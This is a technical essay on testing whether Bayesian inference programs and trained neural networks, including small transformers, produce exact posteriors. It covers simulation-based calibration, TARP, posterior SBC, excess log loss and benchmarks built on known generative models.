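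This advice is hard to follow with only a simulator, because we can't evaluate the likelihood. One alternative in the review by Dax and colleagues is to train a classifier to distinguish true pairs of θ and y from an equal number of pairs in which a draw from the approximate posterior replaces θ. If an ideal classifier gives a pair probability f of being true, then f/(1 − f) is the ratio of the exact posterior density to the approximate one, so a ratio other than 1 indicates an error. A real classifier only estimates this ratio, so a failure to tell the pairs apart may just mean that the classifier is weak.

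### Distances from a random point

Ranks are also harder to use with hundreds of unknowns, because checking each unknown separately can miss errors in how they vary together. *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) proposes Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP), which tests all the unknowns at once. For each simulated pair, TARP chooses a reference point in the space of possible θ and finds the fraction of posterior draws that are closer to that point than the true θ is. If the posterior is exact, this fraction is uniformly distributed across many simulations.

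TARP is equivalent to SBC with the distance from the reference point as the test quantity. It needs only posterior draws, whereas the usual coverage test for many unknowns also needs the approximate posterior's density at each draw, which some generative models can't provide.

Lemos and colleagues prove that correct coverage can guarantee that a reported posterior is exact. Their theorem considers balls centered on a reference point. A ball that holds a given share of the reported posterior must contain the true θ at that same rate, for every share between 0 and 1 and every rule that chooses the reference point from the data. The exact and reported posterior densities must also be continuous, and the reported density must be positive wherever the exact one is.

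The reference point must be allowed to depend on the data. Suppose that, for some group of data sets, the exact probability of a ball changes as we move it while its reported probability stays the same. Moving the balls for those data sets only would then change the overall coverage, so the coverage couldn't be right for both placements. The exact and reported probabilities of small balls must therefore be proportional everywhere. Since both distributions have total probability 1, they are equal.

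An actual test falls well short of these conditions. It uses only one rule for choosing reference points, and it averages over the points, so errors around different points can cancel. With 1,000 posterior draws, it cannot examine balls that hold much less than 0.1 percent of the probability. It also has the same sampling error as any other test with N simulations. The paper's conclusion that TARP is sufficient to prove that inference is accurate therefore holds only for the idealized version.

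The paper demonstrates one exception, using a program that reports the prior. The experiment drew θ from N(0, 1) and simulated 50 measurements with a standard deviation of 0.1. In 500 simulations, the program passed when the reference points were random numbers unrelated to the data. It failed when each reference point was the first measurement plus a random number between 0 and 1.

The prior is not the only case that needs data-dependent reference points, although the paper presents it that way. A program that drops half of the measurements and computes the exact posterior from the rest will also pass unless the reference points depend on the dropped half.

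In a harder example, the unknowns were the 256 pixels of a galaxy image and the data were a distorted, noisy version of it. With 500 simulations and 1,000 posterior draws for each, an exact sampler passed the TARP test, and the test detected the bias in an approximate sampler. The usual coverage test was not feasible with so many unknowns.

### Testing near the observed data

All of these tests average over the prior, which may include many values of θ that the actual data have already ruled out. An analyst with one data set may care little about a program's performance elsewhere. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, propose a version for this situation:

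1. Compute the posterior from the observed data and draw θ from it.
2. Simulate new data from that θ.
3. Compute a second posterior from the observed and new data together.
4. Find the rank of θ among draws from the second posterior, and repeat.

This is ordinary SBC with the first posterior as the prior. If step 3 left out the observed data, even an exact program would fail the test, as in the example from Cai and colleagues near the start. In the normal example, the second posterior is N((y + ỹ)/3, 1/3), where ỹ is the new measurement. Its 90 percent intervals contain θ 90 percent of the time for any observed y.

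The two versions of SBC can disagree in either direction. Säilynoja and colleagues simulated data for 50 groups with five observations each, and programmed the model in two mathematically equivalent ways. Both programs passed with 500 simulations from the prior. When they fixed an observed data set with large group differences and precise measurements, one program failed. With similar groups and noisy measurements, the other clearly overestimated the differences between groups. Stan's automatic warnings also flagged these problems, but not the direction or size of the bias.

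The second example used the numbers of hare and lynx pelts that the Hudson Bay Company collected between 1900 and 1920. Prior SBC suggested a problem after 250 simulations, which took 6.5 hours. The prior allowed combinations of birth and death rates that produced unrealistic populations and very difficult posteriors. Posterior SBC found no problem near the real data, and its 500 simulations took only 2.5 hours.

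Two neural networks, each for a different model of human decision-making, passed prior SBC. On real data, one had only minor problems, but the other was badly calibrated for the average time people take to process what they see.

A program can pass posterior SBC and still compute the wrong posterior, as the authors acknowledge. The θ in step 1 comes from the program under test, so a consistent error can go unnoticed. Suppose a programmer types N(0, 4) as the prior in the normal example instead of N(0, 1). Both posteriors then use the same wrong prior, so the ranks are uniform. Prior SBC can catch this mistake, but it might need 1,000 simulations or more, because the 90 percent intervals would contain θ 93 percent of the time, which is close to the correct rate. The authors think a biased algorithm is very unlikely to be consistent in this way, but they also assume that the model code is correct,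 which isn't true when the prior is mistyped.

Another limitation is that the second posterior uses more data than the one the analyst wants to check, often twice as much, and may be easier or harder to compute. If this is a concern, the analyst can compute the first posterior from only part of the observed data.

### Correcting a posterior that fails

Simulations can also help correct an approximate posterior. Cai and colleagues stretch it around its mean by a constant factor, which they choose in one of two ways. The first is to try many factors and keep the one whose intervals contain the true θ at the stated rate. The second is to divide the difference between each true θ and its posterior mean by the reported standard deviation. These scaled differences should have a standard deviation of 1, so if their standard deviation is 3, the posterior needs to be three times as wide.

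For the normal posterior deliberately made three times too narrow, the first method gave factors between 2.98 and 3.17, depending on the interval, and the second gave 3.08. In the eight-schools problem, a factor of about 2 would have matched the width of accurate posteriors from a slower method, but both correction methods chose about 2.5. The extra width compensated for the fast method's misplaced centres, which were off by an amount that varied between data sets. The corrected intervals had roughly the right coverage but were too wide and still off-centre.

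Bretherton and colleagues criticize the constant factor for this reason. Their method, Bayesian score calibration, searches for the transformation of the posterior that gets the best average score on simulated pairs under a proper scoring rule. Bretherton and colleagues let the shift vary with θ, whereas earlier work used a single shift and stretch for all data sets.

They tried both versions on a quantity that starts at 10 and drifts randomly towards a long-run mean μ. The approximate model wrongly assumes that the quantity has settled by the time it is measured. They fitted the corrections to 100 simulated data sets and tested them on 1,000 others. In the table, the error is the average squared distance between posterior draws and the true μ.

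| Posterior for μ | 89% intervals containing μ | Average standard deviation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 88% | 0.80 | 1.9 |
| Approximate, uncorrected | 10% | 0.20 | 5.3 |
| Same shift and stretch everywhere | 85% | 1.64 | 6.4 |
| Shift varies linearly with μ | 85% | 0.93 | 2.4 |
| Shift is a cubic function of μ | 81% | 0.84 | 2.4 |

The single shift and stretch raised coverage to 85 percent, but only by making the posterior twice as wide as the exact one, and its error was larger than with no correction. The linear shift achieved the same coverage with much less excess width. The cubic shift had lower coverage, probably because 100 data sets were too few to fit the extra terms reliably.

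In the epidemic example, the researchers repeated the correction several times, each time simulating new data near the latest corrected posterior. They tested it on 1,000 data sets that all had the same true θ. The results therefore measure fixed-parameter coverage, and even exact 89 percent intervals need not contain the truth 89 percent of the time. For the recovery rate, the exact intervals contained the truth in 94.5 percent of the data sets and the uncorrected intervals in none. After five rounds and 500 simulated data sets, the corrected intervals contained it in 93 percent. But the corrected posteriors were about three times as wide as the exact ones.

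## What can be measured when the exact posterior can be computed?

If we can compute the exact posterior, we can compare a program's forecast with the correct one on every data set, so we don't need to average over many runs to detect its errors. We also know in advance the best score that any forecaster with the same data can expect. Only some generative models have posteriors that we can compute exactly, but they cover quite different kinds of inference.

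### Four models with exact predictions

Coin flips are the simplest case. The uniform prior belongs to the beta family, whose densities are proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. Seeing r heads in n flips multiplies the density by θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ, so the posterior is another beta distribution, with a + r and b + n − r in place of a and b. The probability of heads on the next flip is its mean:

P(heads | r heads in n flips) = (a + r)/(a + b + n).

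Setting a = b = 1 gives Laplace's rule. With a = b = 50, a prior concentrated on nearly fair coins, two heads in a row raise the forecast only from 0.50 to 0.51.

Linear regression predicts a number from a list of inputs x. The outcome is xᵀw plus normal noise of variance σ², and the weights w have the prior N(0, I/α). If the matrix X holds the past inputs, one row per observation, and the vector y holds the past outcomes, the posterior for w is normal with covariance S and mean m:

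S = (αI + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹, m = SXᵀy/σ².

The posterior predictive at a new input x is N(xᵀm, σ² + xᵀSx). The term xᵀSx comes from uncertainty about the weights. With a single weight, one observation at x = 1 and α = σ² = 1, the prediction at x = 1 is N(y/2, 3/2), as in the normal example. A Gaussian process, which puts a joint normal distribution on a function's values at all inputs, has similar formulas.

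In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes at random and produces a visible symbol at each step. Let T(s | s′) be the probability of moving from state s′ to state s, and E(o | s) the probability that state s produces symbol o. The forecaster knows both tables but not the states. With five states and 20 steps there are about 95 trillion possible state sequences, but the forward recursion avoids listing them. If αₜ₋₁(s′) is the posterior probability of state s′ after t − 1 symbols, then after the next symbol oₜ

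αₜ(s) ∝ E(oₜ | s) Σ T(s | s′) αₜ₋₁(s′),

where the sum is over s′ and the results are scaled to add up to 1. The sum moves the old probabilities forward one step, and the factor E(oₜ | s) applies Bayes' rule to the new symbol. To predict the next symbol, we move the probabilities forward once more and average E over the states.

Suppose a dealer has two coins. The first lands heads 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. After each flip, the dealer keeps the same coin with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. Starting from equal odds, one head raises the probability that the dealer used the first coin to 0.9. The possible switch lowers this to 0.82 for the next flip, so the forecast of heads is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. If that flip lands tails, the probability that it came from the first coin is 0.34, and the next forecast of heads falls to 0.40.

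The last model is a random one-to-one mapping of V symbols, with all V! mappings equally likely. At step k, the forecaster has seen k − 1 input-output pairs and must predict the output for a new input. There are (V − k + 1)! mappings consistent with those pairs, and (V − k)! of them send the new input to any particular unused output. Each unused output therefore has probability 1/(V − k + 1), and the others have probability 0.

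*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) uses the last three models to test neural networks. It sets V = 20, which allows 2.4 × 10¹⁸ mappings, far too many for a network to memorize.

### The lowest possible log loss

The log loss of a forecast is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, with 1 bit equal to 0.693 nats. For a given data set, let p(ỹ) be the exact posterior predictive and q(ỹ) the reported one. Outcomes follow p, so the expected log loss is

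−Σ p(ỹ) log q(ỹ) = −Σ p(ỹ) log p(ỹ) + Σ p(ỹ) log [p(ỹ)/q(ỹ)].

The first term on the right is the entropy of p, H(p), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is even for someone who knows p. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q). Because ln t is at most t − 1, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if q = p. Averaging over data sets gives

expected log loss = E[H(p)] + E[KL(p‖q)].

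The lowest expected log loss that any forecaster can achieve with the same data is E[H(p)], the average entropy of the exact posterior predictive p. A program's excess log loss above this minimum equals the average KL divergence between p and the program's forecast. If the excess is zero, the program reports the exact predictive for almost every data set, which calibration alone does not guarantee.

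For the coin from the uniform generator, the exact forecasts after two flips are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, with entropies of 0.562, 0.693 and 0.562 nats. The average entropy, 0.606 nats, is the lowest attainable expected loss.

| Forecast of heads on the third flip | Expected log loss (nats) | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 0.606 | 0 |
| Always 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.087 |
| Observed share of heads | Infinite | Infinite |
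| θ from the generator's log | 0.500 | −0.106 |

Predicting the observed share of heads gives infinite loss because it assigns tails zero probability after two heads, and a quarter of those coins then land tails. The forecaster who reads θ achieves a loss below the minimum by using extra information. If a program scores clearly below the minimum, the test answers have probably leaked into its data.

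Excess log loss and calibration can rank forecasters differently. In the normal example, suppose two forecasters predict a second measurement. One treats y/2 as the true θ and predicts N(y/2, 1), which is overconfident. The other ignores y and predicts N(0, 2), which is perfectly calibrated. The overconfident forecast is still much closer to the exact one, with an excess log loss of 0.047 nats compared with 0.144 for the calibrated forecast.

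Knowing p also makes the measurement more precise. Suppose we use 100 coins to estimate how much the forecaster who always answers 1/2 loses relative to the exact forecast. If we average the difference between their log losses on the actual third flips, the standard error is 0.039 nats, almost half of the loss we are trying to measure. If we instead average the divergence for each pair of flips, the standard error is 0.006 nats, because the randomness of the third flip no longer adds to the error.

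A program can predict each outcome exactly when outcomes are taken one at a time and still have the wrong posterior. Suppose a coin's probability of heads, θ, has a uniform prior. After two heads, a program that puts all its posterior probability on θ = 3/4 gives the right probability for the third flip. But it gives two more heads a probability of 9/16, or 0.56, when the exact answer is ∫₀¹ θ² · 3θ² dθ = 0.60. Scoring joint forecasts of several outcomes can reveal this error.

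*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) shows that this matters for real methods. The researchers generated classification problems with random neural networks and scored seven methods. Losses on single predictions were almost the same, from 0.122 to 0.130, but losses on ten predictions at once ranged from 0.95 to 1.38. Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for these problems, so the researchers measured divergence from the simulator's true class probabilities. This adds the same constant to every method's excess log loss, like the 0.106 nats in the coin example. The constant doesn't change the ranking, but we can't tell how close the best method is to the exact posterior.

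We can also check the posterior for θ directly by training a classifier to distinguish the program's draws from exact ones. If the distributions match, the classifier should be right half the time. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) applies this test to a model of two queues with unknown arrival rates, service rates and numbers of servers. When the classifier compared two halves of the reference draws, its accuracy was 50.2 percent. Its accuracy was 53.6 percent when it compared reference draws with those from a neural network trained on 100,000 simulations, and 63.0 percent with those from a network that treated the numbers of servers as continuous.

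### Which errors does each measure catch?

In the mapping task with V = 20 and k = 11, the forecaster has seen ten pairs, so ten outputs remain. The exact forecast gives each of them a probability of 10 percent, and its entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

| Model's forecast | Entropy | Calibrated? | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for each remaining output (exact) | 3.32 bits | Yes | 0 |
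| 5% for each of the 20 outputs | 4.32 bits | Yes | 1 bit |
| 10% for each excluded output | 3.32 bits | No | Infinite |
| 9.9% for each remaining output, 0.1% for each excluded one | 3.40 bits | Nearly | 0.014 bits |

The model that gives every output 5 percent does not use the observed pairs. It is still calibrated, because each output is correct 5 percent of the time over many random mappings, but its entropy and log loss are both 1 bit too high. The third model has exactly the right entropy but puts all its probability on outputs that cannot occur. A calibration check detects this because the outputs it gives 10 percent never occur.

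A model must be exact if it is perfectly calibrated and its average entropy equals the exact posterior's. Of the outputs to which a calibrated model gives probability v, a fraction v occur across many data sets. Each one that occurs adds −log v to the log loss, so on average each output adds −v log v, the same amount it adds to the model's entropy. A calibrated model's expected log loss therefore equals its average entropy, and its excess log loss is its average entropy minus the exact posterior's. If the two entropies are equal, the excess is zero and the model is exact. The excess is 4.32 − 3.32 = 1 bit for the model that gives every output 5 percent, and 0.693 − 0.606 = 0.087 nats for the coin forecaster who always answers 1/2.

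Agarwal and colleagues use the average absolute difference in entropy as their main measure. They acknowledge that different distributions can have the same entropy, but argue that entropy is enough in tasks as structured as theirs. The third model is a counterexample, although a network trained to minimize log loss is very unlikely to behave like it. They also compute the divergence, which would have detected such a model.

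The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters because KL(q‖p) is infinite when a model gives some probability to outputs that the exact forecast rules out. The last model in the table does this, as does almost any neural network. Agarwal and colleagues write the divergence in this order but report tiny values, so they presumably computed KL(p‖q) or replaced the zero probabilities with very small numbers.

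### How much of a calibration gap is noise?

Even a perfect forecaster's calibration plot strays from the diagonal. In a bin of n forecasts with probability p, the observed frequency has the same binomial standard deviation as observed coverage, √(p(1 − p)/n). The average absolute size of a normal error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so

expected gap ≈ 0.80 √(p(1 − p)/n).

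Even when forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the observed frequency differs from the forecast probability by chance. For 100 independent forecasts of 50 percent, the standard error is 5 percentage points and the average absolute difference is 0.80 times that, or about 4 points. The average difference falls to about 1.3 points with 1,000 forecasts and 0.4 points with 10,000.

Many papers summarize the plot by its expected calibration error, the average gap across bins, weighted by the number of forecasts in each. Because the gaps are absolute values, they don't cancel, so even a calibrated forecaster always gets a positive error. Using more bins increases this error, since each bin then has fewer forecasts. In the queueing example from *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters*, the network's error on 1,000 test cases was 0.025 with 5 bins and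 0.059 with 50. The expected error of a perfectly calibrated network rose from 0.019 to 0.056, so nearly all of the increase was noise.

*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) finds that binned errors can settle at a noise floor that is about the same for calibrated and miscalibrated forecasts. A measure based on cumulative differences between outcomes and forecasts distinguished the two much better, because with more data it approached zero only for calibrated forecasts.

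Another solution is to show on the plot how much variation to expect from chance. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) adds a band that contains 90 percent of the curves a calibrated forecaster would produce, so that readers can see which departures from the diagonal are too large to attribute to chance. *Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?* (2019) plots a simulated forecaster that is calibrated by definition, and all of its points fall within the 99 percent bars.

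These bands don't require a known generative model, since we can simulate outcomes from the forecasts. But if we can compute the exact probability q(y) of the event, we can remove most of the noise by averaging q(y) over the data sets in each bin instead of counting how often the event happens. As shown earlier, this average is the frequency that the plot estimates. An exact program then has no gap, even with a single forecast per bin. For the forecaster who always answers 1/2, 100 coins give a standard error of 2 percentage points instead of 5.

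### A benchmark with real inputs

Exact models can use real inputs. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) kept the inputs of 13 real datasets, on subjects such as concrete, diamonds and white wine, and replaced the targets with simulated ones. For each task they drew a function f from a known prior, evaluated it at the training inputs, and added normal noise of known variance. They then conditioned the same prior on these simulated data to get a reference posterior with the correct prior and data model.

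The prior was a Gaussian process, a sum of 200 regression trees, or a neural network with 50 hidden units and random weights. Sums of trees have jumps, while this network's functions are smooth. The noise was constant, increased steadily in one direction, was high in two separate regions, or jumped at a boundary. The training inputs either covered the whole range of the data or left out the outermost fifth. The researchers generated each of the resulting 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks ten times with new random draws.

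They define a method's uncertainty at an input x as the expected squared error of its prediction a(x) under the reference posterior. If the noise variance is σ²(x) and the posterior for f(x) has mean m(x) and variance v(x), then

expected squared error = σ²(x) + v(x) + (a(x) − m(x))².

This has the same form as the identity for log loss. The first two terms are the lowest expected error possible with these data, and the third is the method's excess error. Wizgall and colleagues call σ²(x) the aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot reduce, and v(x) + (a(x) − m(x))² the epistemic uncertainty.

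Each of 17 methods estimated epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty at up to 1,500 new inputs per dataset. The score was the rank correlation between a method's estimates and the true values, which is 1 if the method orders the inputs correctly from least to most uncertain. Average correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty.

Two methods, VLGP and SNGP-Het, came closest on both. VLGP uses one Gaussian process for the function and another for the logarithm of the noise variance. SNGP-Het is a neural network with a constraint that helps keep dissimilar inputs apart and an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer. An ordinary Gaussian process was also among the top three for epistemic uncertainty, but it assumes constant noise and so cannot rank inputs by noise level.

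For every method, the epistemic estimates tracked v(x) more closely than they tracked the full epistemic uncertainty. They were better indicators of where the data left many functions plausible than of where the method's own predictions were inaccurate.

These scores do not measure calibration, because a method whose uncertainties are all ten times too small gets the same rank correlation as one with uncertainties of the right size. A low score also doesn't prove that a method computes its posterior badly, because the methods were not given the prior or the noise level. Tree-based methods had an average rank of 9.0 when trees generated the functions and 12.8 otherwise. Gaussian processes and neural networks gained less than one rank from a matching prior. The top three and bottom two methods were the same under all three priors.

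The benchmark also casts doubt on a common substitute for a reference posterior, which is to test whether a method is more uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and used the methods' estimates of epistemic uncertainty to detect red ones. The resulting ranking of methods closely matched the benchmark's when the red wines were far from the training data, but the agreement disappeared when red and white wines were compared at equal distances from that data. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for image classifiers. In one experiment, the method that was best at detecting unfamiliar images came fourteenth of fifteen at ranking images by excess loss.

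### Who checks the reference?

The Gaussian process posterior has an exact formula, but the tree and neural network posteriors were approximated with MCMC, so Wizgall and colleagues ran the rank test on all three. The histograms were flat, and the 90 percent intervals contained the true function value 89.9 percent of the time for the Gaussian process, 90.2 percent for trees and 90.1 percent for neural networks.

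Draws that ignored the data could also pass these tests, so the researchers measured the correlation between the posterior mean and the true function. The median correlation was between 0.94 and 1.00, depending on the prior. This rules out a sampler that ignores the data completely, but not one that loses a small part of the information.

The samplers provide more direct evidence. Running the tree sampler's warm-up four times as long changed the posterior standard deviation by at most about 5 percent on two of the largest datasets. For the neural network prior, the researchers ran four separate chains and rejected a task if the chains disagreed noticeably at any input. They replaced 5 percent of the random draws when the training data covered the whole range, and 9 percent when the outermost fifth was missing. This selection does not depend directly on f, so it should leave an exact posterior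 calibrated, but it removes some of the tasks that are hardest for MCMC.

The remaining errors are probably too small to affect the main results. The same methods came out best and worst under the Gaussian process prior, where the reference is exact.

### Are exact models too simple?

Coin flips and random mappings are much simpler than most data people care about, and a method that handles them may fail elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues call their tasks "deliberately simplified" but defend them as a minimum standard, because if a network can't follow Bayes' rule where the answer is known, there is little reason to think it does so with natural language. Osband and colleagues similarly argue that success on their testbed is not very impressive but failure may reveal a fundamental flaw.

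This is a good defence of using simple models to find faults, but not of using them to certify a method. Even a failure can be hard to interpret if the method has a different prior, as the tree-based methods show. Simulators do have one clear advantage over a fixed collection of real data. Researchers can always generate new test cases, so they can't gradually tune their methods to the answers of one test set. Osband and colleagues report that their results changed little with other network widths and activation functions, and that later work found the same pattern on popular real datasets.

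Using real inputs with simulated targets partly answers the objection. Real inputs are correlated, unevenly spread and sometimes extreme, which affects where a method has enough data to make good predictions. *TabMGP* (2025) explains that this setup is a compromise, since real datasets have no exactly known target and fully synthetic ones tend to have unrealistically simple inputs.

Not every such benchmark provides an exact posterior. *TabMGP* fits a neural network to real data and treats that network as the true function. Because there is only one true function and no prior, repeated simulation measures fixed-parameter coverage. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) also keeps the inputs of 13 real datasets, but it draws its functions from four families and makes some of those functions bounded, discontinuous or nearly constant. The resulting mixture is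 more varied than a single prior, but its posterior has no simple formula.

The relationship between inputs and targets is still artificial. Wizgall and colleagues brought it closer to reality by fitting their Gaussian process prior's settings to the real targets. But the actual strength of concrete may depend on its ingredients in ways that no draw from that prior would resemble, and real measurement errors may not be normally distributed.

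Real labels can sometimes provide a reference too. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* uses images that many people have labelled, and estimates each label's true probability by the share of people who chose it. This avoids inventing a relationship between images and labels, but the estimates are noisy. With 50 labels per image, for example, an estimate of 50 percent has a standard error of 7 percentage points. We can also use the labels only to estimate the probabilities for each image, not to determine what someone with a limited training set should believe about them. We would need a prior over the ways people might label images to do that, and nobody knows the correct one.

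## Do neural networks trained on a known generative model learn the exact posterior?

On simple tasks, some networks come very close to the exact posterior predictive. It is the only forecast that minimizes expected log loss, so a network that reaches the minimum must compute it. But networks can fall short of the minimum, and a network trained on few tasks may learn the posterior for a different prior from the one its designers intended.

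### Why log loss has only one optimum

Suppose we train a network on simulated cases. For each case, the simulator draws θ from the prior, then draws a context c and a target t given θ. In the coin example, c could be the first two flips and t the third. The network takes c as input and returns a distribution q(t | c), and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the log loss −log q(t | c).

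For a given context c, the target follows the exact posterior predictive, p(t | c). The expected log loss of a prediction q exceeds that of p by KL(p‖q), which is positive unless q = p. The exact posterior predictive is therefore the unique minimizer of the expected log loss averaged over contexts, except on a set of contexts with total probability zero.

Training the network doesn't require computing a posterior. Of the simulated sequences that start with two heads, three quarters have heads on the third flip, so the expected loss after two heads is −(3/4) ln q − (1/4) ln(1 − q), where q is the forecast probability of heads. Setting the derivative to zero gives q = 3/4, the answer from Laplace's rule. If the target is θ instead, the same argument shows that the optimum is the posterior, p(θ | c).

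Agarwal and colleagues prove the theorem for sequence models and point out that it applies to every architecture. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, states it together with an assumption that is easy to overlook, that some network of the chosen type can get close to the optimum. In practice, four things can go wrong:

- The network may be unable to represent the posterior predictive. If it gives the same forecast for every context, for example, it can do no better than 1/2 for the coin, which is calibrated but not exact.
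- Optimization may stop short. Training changes the weights in small steps, and these need not lead to the lowest possible loss.
- There may be too few simulations. If training reuses the same cases, the network can lower its loss by memorizing their targets, and its forecasts for new cases get worse.
- The inputs may lie outside the training range. A context that never occurs in training has no effect on the loss, so even a perfectly trained network could return anything for it.

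The theorem concerns the function from contexts to forecasts. The posterior here is over θ, the unknown that the simulator draws. A trained network has one fixed set of weights, and Agarwal and colleagues say they do not claim a posterior over those weights. Bayesian neural networks, by contrast, start from a prior over the weights and average the forecasts of many networks that fit the training data.

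### Small transformers on tasks with known answers

Agarwal and colleagues measured how close networks get to the exact posterior on the mapping, hidden Markov and regression tasks described earlier. Their main networks were transformers with at most 2.7 million weights. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, processes a sequence in layers. Each layer has an attention step that lets one position retrieve information from others.

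For the mapping task, the network trained for 150,000 steps on 64 new random mappings of 20 symbols per step, fewer than 10 million in all and a negligible share of the possible mappings. On 2,000 new mappings, the entropy of its forecasts differed from the exact entropy by an average of 0.003 bits. For inputs that had not yet appeared in the sequence, the divergence was 0.00082 nats. An otherwise exact forecaster who put 0.08 percent of the probability on excluded outputs would have the same excess log loss.

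The hidden Markov task had five hidden states and five symbols, with new transition and emission tables for every sequence. The input began with a header that encoded both tables, so the network had to track the hidden state but did not have to infer the parameters. This makes the task easier than most real problems of this kind. Agarwal and colleagues trained on sequences of 20 symbols and also tested on longer ones. They also trained a version of the network without attention in its top two layers. The table gives the average entropy error in bits.

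| Sequence length | Full transformer | No attention in the top two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20, as in training | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

The entropy of a forecast over five symbols can't exceed 2.32 bits, so an error of 1.79 bits is close to total failure. The second network would have looked excellent in tests run only at the training length.

The full transformer did much better. Its error grew smoothly with position, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it had learned a recursion that works at any position, not a calculation tied to the first 20. Their conclusion is supported by the fact that renumbering the hidden states made almost no difference to its accuracy. But if the first 20 positions of the 30-symbol sequences were as accurate as in the shorter test, the last ten had an average error of about 0.037 bits, roughly 500 times that of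 the first 20. The network learned a close approximation to the forward recursion, which is noticeably more accurate at the positions that occurred in training.

Agarwal and colleagues call their measure "entropy calibration error", although it does not compare stated probabilities with frequencies, and a forecast with the right entropy can still be wrong. Their direct measures are more convincing but not entirely consistent. For the hidden Markov task, they report a divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, a distance of 0.018 implies a divergence of at least 0.00065 nats, or 0.00016 if they left out the usual factor of one half in the distance. Both bounds are above the reported divergence. The error is small in either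 case, but there is little reason to trust the last digits of these figures.

The regression task had three unknown weights and six noisy observations, and the network divided its forecast among 41 bins. The forecast diverged from the exact predictive distribution by 0.034 nats, compared with 0.22 for a network of similar size without attention. This is a good approximation, but the error is similar in size to the 0.047 nats that a forecaster loses in the normal example by mistakenly treating y/2 as the true θ.

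### The same optimum for every architecture

Agarwal and colleagues also compared transformers with an LSTM, Mamba and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. Mamba does the same, but its update rule depends more flexibly on the input. The MLP receives the whole context at once and has neither attention nor a memory. The researchers added a recall task, in which the network reads 16 pairs of symbols and must then return the partner of a given symbol. The task tests memory more than inference, because the right answer is certain.

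| Architecture | Mapping: entropy error | Hidden Markov: entropy error | Recall: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 bits | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 bits | 0.411 bits | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits | about chance |

All four networks have the same optimum in theory, so the differences must come from capacity or optimization. Agarwal and colleagues explain the differences by what each task requires. The mapping task only requires a network to remember which outputs have appeared, which the LSTM can do. The hidden Markov task requires a network to update five probabilities at every step using tables from the header, and the LSTM did no better than the MLP on it. The recall task requires a network to look up an earlier item by its content, which attention does.

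This explanation fits the results, but the paper presents it as a "structural theorem" about what each architecture can do, which the experiments can't establish. An LSTM that fails after one training procedure might succeed after another, and the authors acknowledge that a better starting point or more tuning could narrow the gaps.

The transformer's error depended heavily on the set-up. In this comparison, its error on the hidden Markov task was 0.049 bits, about 650 times the 0.000075 bits in the main experiment. The paper attributes the difference to a smaller model, but it gives the sizes as 2.7 million weights here and 2.68 million in the main experiment, so something other than size must explain most of the gap.

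### Which prior does a network learn?

The networks above received a new task in every sequence. Often, though, the designer draws M tasks once from a wide family and trains on them repeatedly. By the theorem, the prior is then given by the M tasks rather than the wide family, because the M tasks generate the training data.

Suppose a network is trained only on flips of two coins drawn from the uniform generator, with θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.7. After two heads, the coin with θ = 0.7 has a posterior probability of 92 percent, and the exact forecast of a third head is 0.66. Laplace's rule, which is exact when θ is drawn uniformly, gives 0.75. Each forecast is calibrated for coins drawn from its own prior and miscalibrated for coins drawn from the other.

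More data do not help a forecaster who knows only the two coins. Suppose a new coin with θ = 0.5 lands heads 50 times in 100 flips. Under the two-coin prior, the odds are almost a million to one that this is the coin with θ = 0.7, so the forecast of heads is 70 percent, while Laplace's rule gives 50 percent. A calibration test that draws only from the two training coins would not reveal this error.

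The question of which prior a trained network adopts goes back to *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós et al., 2023). Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression with a limited number of weight vectors, each defining a task. With few tasks, the networks behaved like the exact posterior for those tasks. With a large but finite number, they could solve new tasks from the wider family of regression tasks.

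Raventós and colleagues show that the networks departed from the best possible predictor for their own training tasks, so the two priors becoming indistinguishable as M grows isn't the whole explanation. By the theorem's standard, the networks had failed to minimize their loss, which made them more useful. A plausible reason for this failure is that the exact answer for M tasks requires a network to store every task and compare it with the data, while the exact answer for the wide family has a simple formula.

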